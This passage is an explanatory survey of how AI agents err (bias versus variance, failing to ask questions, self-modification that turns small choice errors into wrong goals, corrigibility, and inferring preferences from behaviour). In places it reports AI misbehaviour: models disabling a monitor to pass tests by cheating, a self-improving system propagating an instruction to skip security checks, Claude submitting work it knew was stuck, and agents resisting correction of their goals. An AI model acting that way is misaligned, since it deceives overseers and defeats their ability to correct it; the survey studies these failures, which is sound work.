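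In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments on size. The measure also ignores how much error there is. A broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. An extremely capable model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance counts as a hot mess, though that seems to be little reason for reassurance.

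Two of the study's authors replied in the discussion. One agreed that "coherence" had misled readers, since the study measured only how consistent errors are between attempts, and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligent systems. The other apologised for sloppiness in the summary, which they revised, but defended the results. This author argued that if a model's unintended behaviour is mostly variance, any wrong goal it pursues will vary between copies and from day to day, which is safer. That seems right for agents that make honest errors, but a deceptive agent that behaved well whenever it was under test would show no errors to separate into bias and variance.

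Another commenter thought the result about length was obvious, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks. But more mistakes do not necessarily mean more incoherence. On a pass-or-fail test, incoherence is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the failure rate, so it falls as a model fails more often and reaches zero when the model always fails.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* raises a better objection to the comparison between long and short attempts. A short chain of reasoning may be able to justify only one or two of a question's four possible answers, while a long one may be able to justify all of them. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. The correlation between length and variation would still help predict how an agent will fail, but it would not show that long reasoning makes a model less coherent.

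Another criticism is that the measure combines different kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of something it read thousands of words earlier, fail to seek information it could have got by asking one question, or take everything into account and still choose badly because its training left a gap in its values. The critic expects lost context to be the most common, since it should get worse as a task gets longer, and proposes a test. Researchers would take cases where an agent failed and restate the goal, or the relevant safety information, just before the decision. If the agent now chose correctly, it had lost the context. If it still failed, they would give it a way to ask for more information. Any remaining failures would be gaps in values.

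Nobody seems to have run this test on the study's own data. In a similar experiment, Li and colleagues told one of their fast models its next sub-goal in the simulated house, which raised its accuracy by 16 points. Adding facts about the situation raised it by at most 5 points. The last step of the proposed test would also be a problem, because an agent that can ask may still not do so, and its failure would then look like a gap in values.

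### Why bias does not mean wrong values

Incompetence can cause bias as well as variance, so bias in an agent's errors is not a reliable sign of wrong values. Hägele and colleagues encourage readers to link bias with wrong values by comparing failures that are mostly bias to misalignment. But they also believe that the goals in their tasks were well specified, so value misspecification can hardly explain the bias they measured. Much of it presumably came from models that lacked the knowledge to answer correctly.

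An agent with a false belief repeats the same error for as long as it holds the belief. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the effects of policies that researchers have already studied. One of the hardest cases for the models was a well-known study of day-care centres, in which parents came late more often after the centres began to fine them. A model that expects the fines to reduce lateness is wrong about their effect, but there is nothing wrong with its values. When the models got the direction of an effect wrong, they mostly predicted the intuitive one. Taking the majority answer from ten attempts raised overall accuracy only from 79.6% to 80.5%.

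Other studies have similar findings. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that every model tested predicted that scientific advances would come later than they did, by a median of four months for one model and more than two years for another. *MortarBench* (2026) tests agents that process mortgage applications, using each question twice with different documents. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong if it had got the first wrong. For the other models, the ratio was between 3.0 and 6.8. The paper attributes the vast majority of errors to false beliefs.

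That last inference is unjustified, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model guesses at random on a fifth of the questions, getting half of those wrong, and gets 2% of the rest wrong. Its ratio would be nearly 6, even though it has no false beliefs.

Variance is not a reliable sign of incompetence either. When Hägele and colleagues repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, its choice changed with almost every attempt. That choice was a stated preference, not a fact or a calculation. A savings assistant that took the daughter's flat seriously in half its conversations and forgot it in the rest would also have high variance, and its client might fairly say that it didn't reliably want the right thing.

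Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question agreed. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it rose from 14% to 26% in the smaller model. This does not necessarily contradict the finding about length, because the two studies measure different things. If a model gives the right answer half the time and the same wrong answer the other half, its wrong answers always agree, but half its error is variance. Althoubi also compared reasoning with no reasoning, rather than long reasoning with short.

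Later models still vary a good deal from one attempt to the next. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had agents attempt each of its programming tasks five times. The typical spread in scores on one task was 7 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra, 14 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 17 for Claude Fable 5.1. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that agents' scores changed on 18% to 46% of repeated tasks, depending on the model. Neither study splits error into bias and variance, so neither shows whether errors still become more incoherent with length.

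Consistency is also an unreliable sign that an agent is right. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents that took the same steps on every attempt were more often correct overall, but on the hardest tasks this pattern reversed for three of the four models.

### Whether agents know when to ask

An experienced engineer given a vague specification works out what they can and asks about the rest. In *HIL-Bench*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. They took 300 tasks that leading models could usually solve, half software problems and half database queries, and hid three to five pieces of necessary information in each. Of these gaps, 42% were missing details (such as how short a "quick" pit stop in motor racing must be), 36% were ambiguous requests, and 22% were contradictory instructions.

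Most of the gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. Without access to the database, Claude Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps in the database tasks, compared with 61% when it could explore. The agents could put questions to a simulated colleague, which was a language model that gave the missing information if a question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. No task could succeed unless the agent closed every gap. The researchers counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

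| Model | Database tasks solved when told everything | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found | Software tasks solved when told everything | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

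The fall in tasks solved overstates how poor the models' judgement was, because missing one gap was enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four independent gaps will find all four in only 14% of attempts. But no model found even half the gaps in the software tasks. Trinh and colleagues think this is because models have learned so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual choice and carry on.

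An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so the benchmark also measures precision, the share of its questions that are relevant. The main score is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of gaps found, which is low if either is low. An agent that found 80% of the gaps with questions that were only 8% relevant would score 14.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on database tasks, 57.5%, but the worst on software tasks, 29.9%.

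The models failed in different ways. The two GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Gemini asked more questions about databases, but many were too broad.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B. It earned 0.3 for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with software tasks, and vice versa, so the model had learned something general about when to ask. A real colleague would be less patient than the simulated one, and many gaps in real work can be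 filled with a default that nobody would mind.

Failing to ask is a competence error that often leads to a value error. If the agent guesses that a quick pit stop lasts under three seconds and its principal meant two, it has the wrong working goal. The same thing happened when the assistant never asked the client whether she would need money before retirement, and she never mentioned her daughter.

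### How dangerous a well-meaning agent's mistakes are

Christiano considers these errors less urgent than getting an AI's motives right. Discussing Christiano's definition of alignment, Rohin Shah argued that an AI that is trying to help can make mistakes but is much less likely to cause something like human extinction. Shah thought incompetence probably leads to small problems, whereas a powerful optimiser with a slightly wrong objective can cause enormous ones. If people are unsure what they value, a well-motivated AI should realise that it ought to help them work it out and avoid drastic, irreversible actions until they have.

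Wei Dai, another researcher in the discussion, was not convinced. Dai argued that a well-meaning AI could give people so much power so quickly that their moral judgement could not keep up. It could invent things much harder to resist than an addictive game, or sincerely offer people a very persuasive but wrong moral argument. Dai thought the danger of well-motivated AI corrupting human values was comparable to the danger from badly motivated AI.

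Dai also questioned the advice to avoid irreversible actions, because what counts as irreversible depends on what one values. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might think they should spend everything they have on stopping humanity from spreading into space. For them, each year spent on something else is an irreversible loss. An agent that knows very little about its principal's values can't tell which actions are safe in the meantime.

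Christiano agreed that the problem was real, and that an AI could kill everyone by mistake while trying to do what people want. Christiano and Dai disagreed about how big the problem was. Christiano guessed that work on it would do about a tenth as much good as work on motives, and suggested that about ten people work on motives for each one working on harmful changes in values. Dai replied that, as far as Dai knew, about twenty people were working full time on motives and nobody on the other problem, so it needed more attention even by Christiano's figures.

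Reason's distinction helps explain why both sides sound plausible. Shah's argument works well for errors that people notice. If the assistant buys the wrong fund, the client sees it on her next statement and a well-meaning assistant corrects it. Dai's examples are mistakes in Reason's sense, in which the AI carries out its plan as intended but the plan is wrong. If an AI has convinced its principals of a false moral theory, they will approve of what it does next, and its willingness to accept correction will not help because nobody will try to correct it. Nobody knows how often this would happen, but good motives alone don't rule it out.

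### Which remedy works for which error

Repeated sampling reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If assistant B in the earlier example does each job five times independently and takes the majority result, its failure rate on each check falls from 20% to about 6%. Assistant A's failure rate stays at 100% on the two checks it always fails. Similarly, when Hägele and colleagues averaged answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change. Althoubi also tried giving more weight to answers in which a model seemed more confident. In 280 combinations of method, model and test, this never reliably beat a simple majority vote.

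Sampling several attempts is more useful when there is a way to recognise a good one. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 got full marks on all five attempts for only 9 tasks, but on at least one attempt for 47. The equivalent figures for GPT-6 Astra were 15 and 36. Someone who can reliably check results would therefore do better with Claude, and someone who can try only once would do better with GPT-6 Astra. An agent can't take a majority vote over several attempts if the first has already had real effects, such as selling a client's shares.

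Checking catches slips and lapses if the checker knows what should have happened. A second look at the order form will reveal a wrong fund code, but not an out-of-date list of funds if the checker uses the same list, so checking beliefs requires a different source. For plans that combine several known facts, an ordinary program may be the best check, as it was for the models that read every fact correctly and still chose badly. Restating the goal before an important step is a simple precaution against losing track of it.

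Asking questions helps when an agent lacks information, especially information that only the principal has. The agent must notice that something is missing and then act on what it notices. In HiL-Bench, the GPT models mostly failed at the first step, while Claude often failed at the second. Asking helps little when the agent is confident in a false belief, because it sees nothing to ask about, or when the principal is also wrong.

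Choosing reversible actions doesn't prevent these errors, but it reduces the harm they do, whatever their cause. The client can leave the expensive fund at any time, which is an advantage over the account with the withdrawal penalty. But someone has to notice the problem first. If nobody notices for thirty years, she can switch funds just as easily, but she will be about 127,000 dollars short.

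## How fast each kind of error can grow

A well-meaning agent that edits its own code or builds its replacement can pass a small error on to a successor that makes a bigger one. In theory, errors of knowledge stay the same size as the agent rewrites itself, while errors of choice can grow exponentially.

### Why a perfectly rational agent keeps its goals

In 2008, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that an intelligent agent will want to keep its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its later versions pursue them too. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of this claim. At each step, the agent in the paper chooses an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use at the next step. It can make almost any change to itself without using any resources.

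Whether an agent that can change its own goals keeps them depends on how it evaluates the change. Suppose a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the highest score. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, so it makes the change, and may afterwards care only about stopping anyone from reversing it. An "ignorant" agent judges by its present utility function but doesn't realise that the change will affect how it acts, so it is indifferent and might make the change by accident. A "realistic" agent also judges by its present utility function, but it leaves the function alone because it foresees that a later self content with any result would win fewer games.

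Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster. The theorem doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins, and it assumes that the agent knows what each change would do. *Embedded Agency* describes a harder case, in which an agent must trust a successor much more intelligent than itself.

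### Four small imperfections

It would be natural to expect a nearly rational agent to lose nearly nothing by rewriting itself. Tětek and colleagues show that this depends on where the agent falls short. They take realistic agents with the four flaws described earlier and set the size of each:

- **Imperfect choice:** the agent's expected discounted total is within ε of the best possible.
- **A wrong utility function:** the agent misjudges the utility of each step, which lies between 0 and 1, by at most ε.
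- **Wrong beliefs:** the agent misjudges the probability of what it will observe next by at most ε.
- **A wrong discount factor:** the agent uses γ when the correct factor, γ\*, is higher.

To measure the loss at step *t*, they compare the value the agent can expect from then on with the most it could get from the same situation. They discount both from step *t*, not from the start, so a loss at step 50 counts as much as the same loss at step 1. In the order above, the largest possible losses are

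$$\min\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right) \qquad\qquad \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}-\frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)} \qquad\qquad \frac{2(\gamma^*)^{h}-1}{1-\gamma^*}$$

In the last formula, *h* is the number of steps it takes for the agent's weight on a benefit to halve. The formula closely approximates the exact limit in the paper's Theorem 13. The paper's own approximation omits a minus sign. Only the first limit depends on *t*.

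Suppose the correct discount factor is 0.9, so that the most an agent can gain from any step onwards is 10. If ε is 0.01, or the agent discounts by 0.89 instead of 0.9, the limits are:

| Imperfection | Step 1 | Step 30 | Step 50 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice | 0.01 | 0.21 | 1.75 | 10 |
| Wrong utility function | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
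| Wrong discount factor | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The rows are not equally demanding at the start, because an error of 0.01 is a thousandth of the total value but a hundredth of the utility available at each step. The important comparison is how the rows change.

An agent with a wrong utility function might choose at every step between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.98. If it scores both at 0.99 and always takes the worse one, it loses 0.02 per step, which adds up to the full 0.2 after discounting.

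An agent loses more from wrong beliefs because errors compound within a forecast. Suppose one action has no chance of ending all future benefits and another has a 2% chance at each step. An agent that believes both risks are 1% may always choose the dangerous action, and then loses about 1.53 in expectation. But as long as the benefits last, it faces the same prospects at step 50 as at step 1.

The agent with the wrong discount factor gives the first six steps or so as much weight as everything after them, so it may choose six good steps followed by nothing over six bad steps followed by permanent success. Under the correct factor, the first option is worth about 4.7 and the second about 5.3, a loss of about 0.6. The exact limit on the loss is 0.69.

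These losses are modest, unlike the catastrophes that a slightly wrong objective caused in the earlier results, because Tětek and colleagues limit the agent's error in every possible situation and assume that no single step can be worse than 0. These two conditions rule out both the thin spike that Cross and colleagues added to human values and the unlimited losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

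### Why errors of choice can grow

The growth comes from discounting. If the agent adopts a successor that will lose δ at step *t*, the loss counts today as only γ<sup>t−1</sup>δ, where γ is the discount factor. An agent whose choices are within ε of the best may accept any successor whose discounted loss is at most ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup>. With γ = 0.9, the largest loss it may accept grows by about 11% for each step of delay.

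Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. In their example, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. The agent adopts a series of policies that take the good action up to a set step and the bad one from then on. With these numbers, it can act perfectly for 66 steps and then never earn anything again. The loss from this plan is slightly less than 0.01 when measured from the start, but at step 67 it is all the reward still available.

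Making the agent's choices more accurate delays the loss only a little. If they were within 0.001 of the best instead of 0.01, the agent could still lose everything by step 89. Discounting less delays the loss more. With a discount factor of 0.99, the most the agent can gain is 100, so an error of 0.1 is the same relative size as the original 0.01, but the agent could not lose everything until step 689.

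The limit also holds only on average. Suppose an event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at the first step, and a proposed successor would be useless if it did. Adopting that successor lowers expected value by at most 0.009, so the agent may accept it. If the event occurs, the agent has lost everything by step 2.

An agent that knew its choices were imperfect could be more reluctant to rewrite itself, which might help. But Tětek and colleagues point out that any reasoning about its own imperfection would be subject to the same error.

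### How a competence error becomes a value error

Suppose each step is a month and the savings assistant can write its own replacement. One candidate would serve the client faithfully for 66 months and then start using her account to earn commissions for the fund's owner. The assistant's goals still match the client's, but the later harm, discounted to today, is too small to affect its choice, so it adopts this replacement.

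The original mistake was a competence error, because the assistant had the right goal but chose a poor way to pursue it. The replacement has the wrong goal. If it no longer changes course when the client explains what she wants, it isn't an aligned agent. It may also be hard to remove, because a highly rational replacement would protect its new goal for the same reasons Everitt and colleagues give for keeping an old one.

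The theorem doesn't imply that this will happen. It limits how much value successors can lose, whether by becoming less competent or by acquiring different goals. These two causes are hard to separate in the model. Everitt and colleagues note that any policy, however bad, is optimal for some utility function, such as one that rewards the agent only for following that policy.

Agents that have wrong knowledge but choose perfectly don't deteriorate in this way. An agent that overvalues the commissions by 0.01 will keep doing so, but its error won't grow, because it protects its current goal by rejecting any successor that does even slightly worse by that standard.

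That protection is also a disadvantage. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the initial utility function is wrong, a realistic agent will resist attempts to change it. If the agent learns people's values by changing its utility function, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. An aligned agent should therefore protect its standing aim of doing what its principal wants, and leave its working goal open to revision.

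Something similar has happened in a real system, though not through discounting. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second agent and its own method of making improvements. The researchers planted a few tasks involving websites that supplied their own proof of identity. The first agent then gave the second a standing instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks.

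### How much depends on the assumptions

The exponential growth is a worst case. An agent that works perfectly for 66 steps and then stops is as contrived as the thin spike in the earlier theorems, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent would do so badly. For two of the other imperfections, they also consider errors that vary at random. With the same numbers, in their examples the agent loses 0.05 through a wrong utility function and 0.11 through wrong beliefs. They give no such result for imperfect choice, so it is unclear how much an agent with ordinary, random lapses would deteriorate.

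A fixed plan to work for 66 steps and then stop would also be within 0.01 of the best at the start, and it would lose just as much without any rewriting. Tětek and colleagues' comparison excludes such plans because it assumes that an agent that can't rewrite itself stays within ε of the best at every step. The danger arises whenever an agent settles its later behaviour in advance, by rewriting itself or in some other way, and nothing holds that behaviour to the original standard.

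They also assume that the agent can make any change to itself at any time. Present systems can't do this, but an agent with limited powers might achieve the same result more slowly, for example by influencing its operators or the development of its successor.

Discounting matters most. If the principal really cares about each month 10% less than the one before, the loss at step 67 hardly matters to her at the start, and she might accept it. But designers often discount because planning for the distant future is too hard, not because they think it matters less. In that case the loss is as serious as it looks. With no discounting and a fixed final step, the expected loss never exceeds ε, by the same argument, because the agent can no longer make a loss look small by putting it off. But staying within ε may be much harder for the agent when it has to weigh every step equally.

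Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*, study self-modification without discounting. Their agent writes new policies and adds them to a library after validation, while a fixed scorer judges every task. They compare it with other complete procedures, each evaluated on the outcomes its own actions would produce. If the overhead of writing, choosing and carrying out policies grows more slowly than the number of tasks, the agent's average excess loss shrinks to zero. This is encouraging, but the result measures performance by a fixed standard and doesn't cover an agent that changes its goals.

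Tětek and colleagues also assume that the agent discounts exponentially, which excludes conflict between its preferences at different times. If an agent instead discounted hyperbolically from a fixed starting date, giving step *t* a weight of 1/*t*, the same argument would limit the loss at step *t* to *t* times ε, provided there was a final step. At step 50, the limit would be 0.5 instead of 1.75. An agent whose preferences did conflict over time might do worse, because it could also rewrite itself to constrain a later self it disagreed with.

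Intertemporal preference conflict can cause exponential losses even in an agent that doesn't rewrite itself, such as Kleinberg and Oren's procrastinating agent. That agent's loss grows because it keeps repeating the same comparison, whereas the imperfect chooser's loss can result from a single decision at the start.

### What outside correction can do

Tětek and colleagues assume that nobody corrects the agent, and regular correction would change the result considerably. If people restored it to within 0.01 of the best every ten steps, the limit on its expected loss would never exceed 0.026. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a related limit on the share of attainable value an agent can lose if a supervisor can later replace its policy with any other and the agent can still return to its starting state. The thesis concedes that such complete control is unrealistic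 and that an agent might act to avoid correction.

*Corrigibility Transformation* tries to remove an agent's reason for avoiding updates. The method lets the agent refuse any update without penalty, so it gains nothing by hiding or disabling the channel that delivers updates. It scores each action as if the agent had refused the update, and adds a small bonus for accepting. An extension penalises creating successors that would not accept updates. In an experiment, three language models were given coding tasks they could pass only by cheating. They disabled a monitor in 73% of cases when told to pass the tests, but in 1% when told to pursue the transformed goal.

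The theorems behind this method assume that the agent always chooses the best action. An agent whose choices are only within 0.01 of the best could ignore a bonus smaller than 0.01. A designer could make the bonus larger, but would need to know roughly how large the agent's errors are.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does allow for imperfect choice. The agent has five separate objectives, weighted so that deferring to people comes first and its ordinary task comes last, and its successors inherit all five. Nayebi proves a limit on the probability that it will ever act without approval, lie or do something irreversible. But the limit multiplies the agent's error by a sum that grows exponentially with the number of rounds:

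$$1+\frac{1}{\gamma}+\frac{1}{\gamma^2}+\cdots+\frac{1}{\gamma^{T-1}}$$

The theorem's conditions on the weights can hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must care very little about anything beyond the present round. With γ at 0.1, the sum passes a billion after ten rounds, so the guarantee is useful only for very short tasks. This theory therefore still has the exponential growth that Tětek and colleagues found, even with correction built in.

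Correction also requires that the agent can still learn, and an agent that rewrites itself can damage that ability. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes an agent that fits curves to data and allows itself a more complicated curve whenever this improves its score. Each change looks beneficial, but if the curves can become complicated without limit, the agent can fit any finite set of data, including the noise, and a good fit no longer shows that it will predict new cases well. Errors of belief can then grow too, a possibility that Tětek and colleagues exclude by holding the size of those errors fixed.

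Wang and colleagues propose accepting an agent's change to itself only if the change improves results on separate data by a set margin and keeps the agent's complexity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. Their proof assumes that the data always come from the same source. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to safety training. If an agent has changed itself so that it can no longer learn anything general from a finite amount of feedback, people can keep correcting it without effect, even if it never resists.

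Small declines can build up unnoticed if people compare each successor only with the version before it. Suppose each version of the savings assistant serves the client 1% worse than the last. A test that allows a 2% fall from the previous version would pass every version, and the fiftieth replacement would be about 40% worse than the original. Measuring the 2% from the original instead would stop the third replacement. *SAHOO* (2026), a set of safeguards for self-improving systems, measures drift from the initial model for this reason. Testers should also estimate how much value a successor would lose from each later date onwards, without discounting back to the present. The plan to stop working at step 67 would fail that test immediately, if they could predict it.

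Few studies have tested whether any of this works over many rounds of rewriting. Pu and colleagues found that studies of systems that revise their own methods of improvement focus more on gains in ability than on whether safety constraints survive. They recommend starting the original and revised methods from the same state, using each for several rounds, and judging the results by criteria that neither method can change.

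## Telling the three kinds of error apart

A savings assistant that leaves its client in an expensive fund may not know about a cheaper one, may keep putting off the switch, or may care about the fund owner's profits. An observer cannot tell which is true by watching the assistant for longer without assuming something about how it turns its goals into actions.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

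Inverse reinforcement learning, the standard method for inferring what an agent wants from what it does, looks for the reward function that best explains the agent's choices. It usually assumes that the agent chooses well apart from random slips, but people also make systematic mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn about a person's preferences without assuming anything about their rationality.

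In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, a person has a reward function *R*, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner *p*, which turns those scores into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. The observer sees only the policy, *p*(*R*), and has to infer *R* from it. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

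Suppose the savings assistant keeps the expensive fund every month. Here are three combinations of scores and planner that produce this behaviour:

| Planner | Score for keeping the fund | Score for switching | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest score |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest score |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Keeps the fund, whatever the scores |

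The assistant may instead want its client to be rich but never compare fees, which would also fit its behaviour. Every reward function fits, because a planner that ignores rewards would behave the same way under any of them. An agent that tried to help on this basis could do very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the helper does, some reward function it can't rule out would make its loss at least half the worst possible.

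A simple test is to tell the assistant about the cheaper fund and see whether it switches. Switching suggests that it wanted a higher balance all along, but doesn't prove it, because the assistant's policy already includes its response to being told. An assistant that switches could also be following a rule to do as it is told, or could want a lower balance and be extremely bad at getting one. The test is still worth running because hardly anyone would take those alternatives seriously, though that confidence comes from what people assume about agents in general, not from anything this assistant has done.

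### Why simpler explanations are no better

When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Suppose the shortest program for the assistant's whole policy takes 1,000 bits. Any planner and reward function that together produce the policy must take roughly 1,000 bits or more, because adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward function gives a program for the policy. The fixed rule takes hardly more than 1,000 bits, since it consists of the policy and a blank set of scores. The rational and anti-rational planners in the table are almost as short, because their scores can be derived directly from the policy. All three are therefore close to the simplest possible explanation.

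The true explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify where the assistant's judgement goes wrong and by how much. Even if it were short, another explanation would be about as short and predict the same behaviour. This alternative reverses the sign of every score in the true reward function and has the planner reverse them back before using them. The change adds only a brief instruction, so simplicity can barely distinguish an agent from one that has exactly the opposite values and always fails to achieve them.

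Armstrong and Mindermann prove this last result for any programming language that can express such reversals briefly. They only conjecture that the true explanation is complex, though they give good reasons. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for an item, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of this effect for each product. People also disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked participants about a puzzle involving gambles, their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. An explanation that most people would accept therefore includes judgements that we could not infer from any record of behaviour.

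### What extra assumptions can do

People nevertheless often agree about what somebody wants and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Assuming that agents do better than chance by their own standards excludes the anti-rational planner, and assuming that they would act differently if they had different goals excludes the fixed rule. Only an assumption about which goals are plausible would exclude a competent assistant that simply likes expensive funds.

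Given some assumptions, behaviour can reveal a great deal about preferences. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and whose preferences are how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. If the savings assistant freezes a payment whenever the chance of fraud is above 20%, it is treating a missed fraud as four times as bad as a false alarm. An observer couldn't learn this from payments that are almost certainly honest or almost certainly fraudulent, because nearly any trade-off would lead to the same decisions. Doubtful payments reveal much more. The paper proves that uncertain decisions can identify the exact trade-off even of someone who does not choose optimally. But its framework assumes that the person is trying to avoid both kinds of mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann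 say an observer must make assumptions of this kind.

### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build false beliefs and time conflict into the assumptions. They describe an agent by its preferences, its beliefs about the world, how steeply it discounts the future, whether it is naive or sophisticated about this, and how randomly it acts. If θ stands for one complete description and *a* for the actions they observe, then

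$$P(\theta\mid a)\;\propto\;P(a\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)$$

*P*(θ) is how likely the description seemed beforehand, and *P*(*a* | θ) is how likely an agent fitting that description would be to act this way. An algorithm calculates both for every description on a grid and gives the most weight to those for which both are high.

In the paper's main example, Alice sets out along the shortest route to a vegetarian café. She passes a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead, although another branch of the same shop was closer to where she started. She would have gone to the nearer branch if she had only wanted a doughnut, and kept walking if she had only wanted the café. An algorithm that allows only for random slips can fit her behavior only by modeling her as very random.

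Time conflict offers a better explanation. Suppose a doughnut gives Alice 10 units of pleasure on arrival and 4 of regret one step later, while the café gives her 4 units of pleasure and then 10 more. She discounts hyperbolically, so something *d* steps away has a weight of 1/(1 + *d*):

| Where she could eat | Steps away | Value to her at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 6 | 0.93 |
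| Doughnut shop on the way to the café | 7 | 0.81 |
| Café, by the short route | 9 | 1.31 |
| Café, by a longer route that avoids both shops | 11 | 1.10 |

Alice is naive, so she starts on the short route to the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, a doughnut is worth 8 to her and the café, two steps further on, is worth 3.8, so she goes in. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated. When she sets out, she foresees that the short route would end in a doughnut, which is worth only 0.81 to her at that point, so she takes the longer route and reaches the café.

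If Alice is naive, the café must be worth more to her than the doughnut, or she would not have set out for it, but not so much more that she could resist temptation. Beth's detour is harder to interpret in a version of the example that adds a closed noodle shop. She may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The algorithm gives each explanation a probability.

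An algorithm that allows for preferences that conflict over time can also infer that an agent prefers the option it chooses less often. Evans and colleagues gave such an algorithm three trips by one agent, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café after a detour. It put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 59%. An algorithm that didn't allow for such conflict inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café trip as a random slip.

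Evans and colleagues then asked people to judge the same trips. Of 50 participants, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, which is close to the algorithm's estimate but also to an even split. In another experiment, 120 people had seen evidence that the agent liked the café and knew it had accurate information. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Without that background, smaller groups more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference for one branch. The algorithm's three most plausible explanations matched theirs.

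This agreement shows that the algorithm is built on some of the same assumptions people make about one another, but not that those assumptions are right. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need some other standard, especially for complex choices. The algorithm also excludes anti-rational agents, because its randomness setting ranges only from pure chance to perfect choice.

### When the model of the agent is wrong

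Steinhardt and Evans warn in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning that an algorithm may predict people's actions well and still be wrong about their values, because it has the wrong model of what they can do, what they know or what they are planning. If its model treats an impossible action as one the person could have taken, the algorithm may infer that they strongly wanted to avoid it. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes they knew it was closed may infer that they like walking. If someone keeps forgetting their password, it may infer that they enjoy resetting it.

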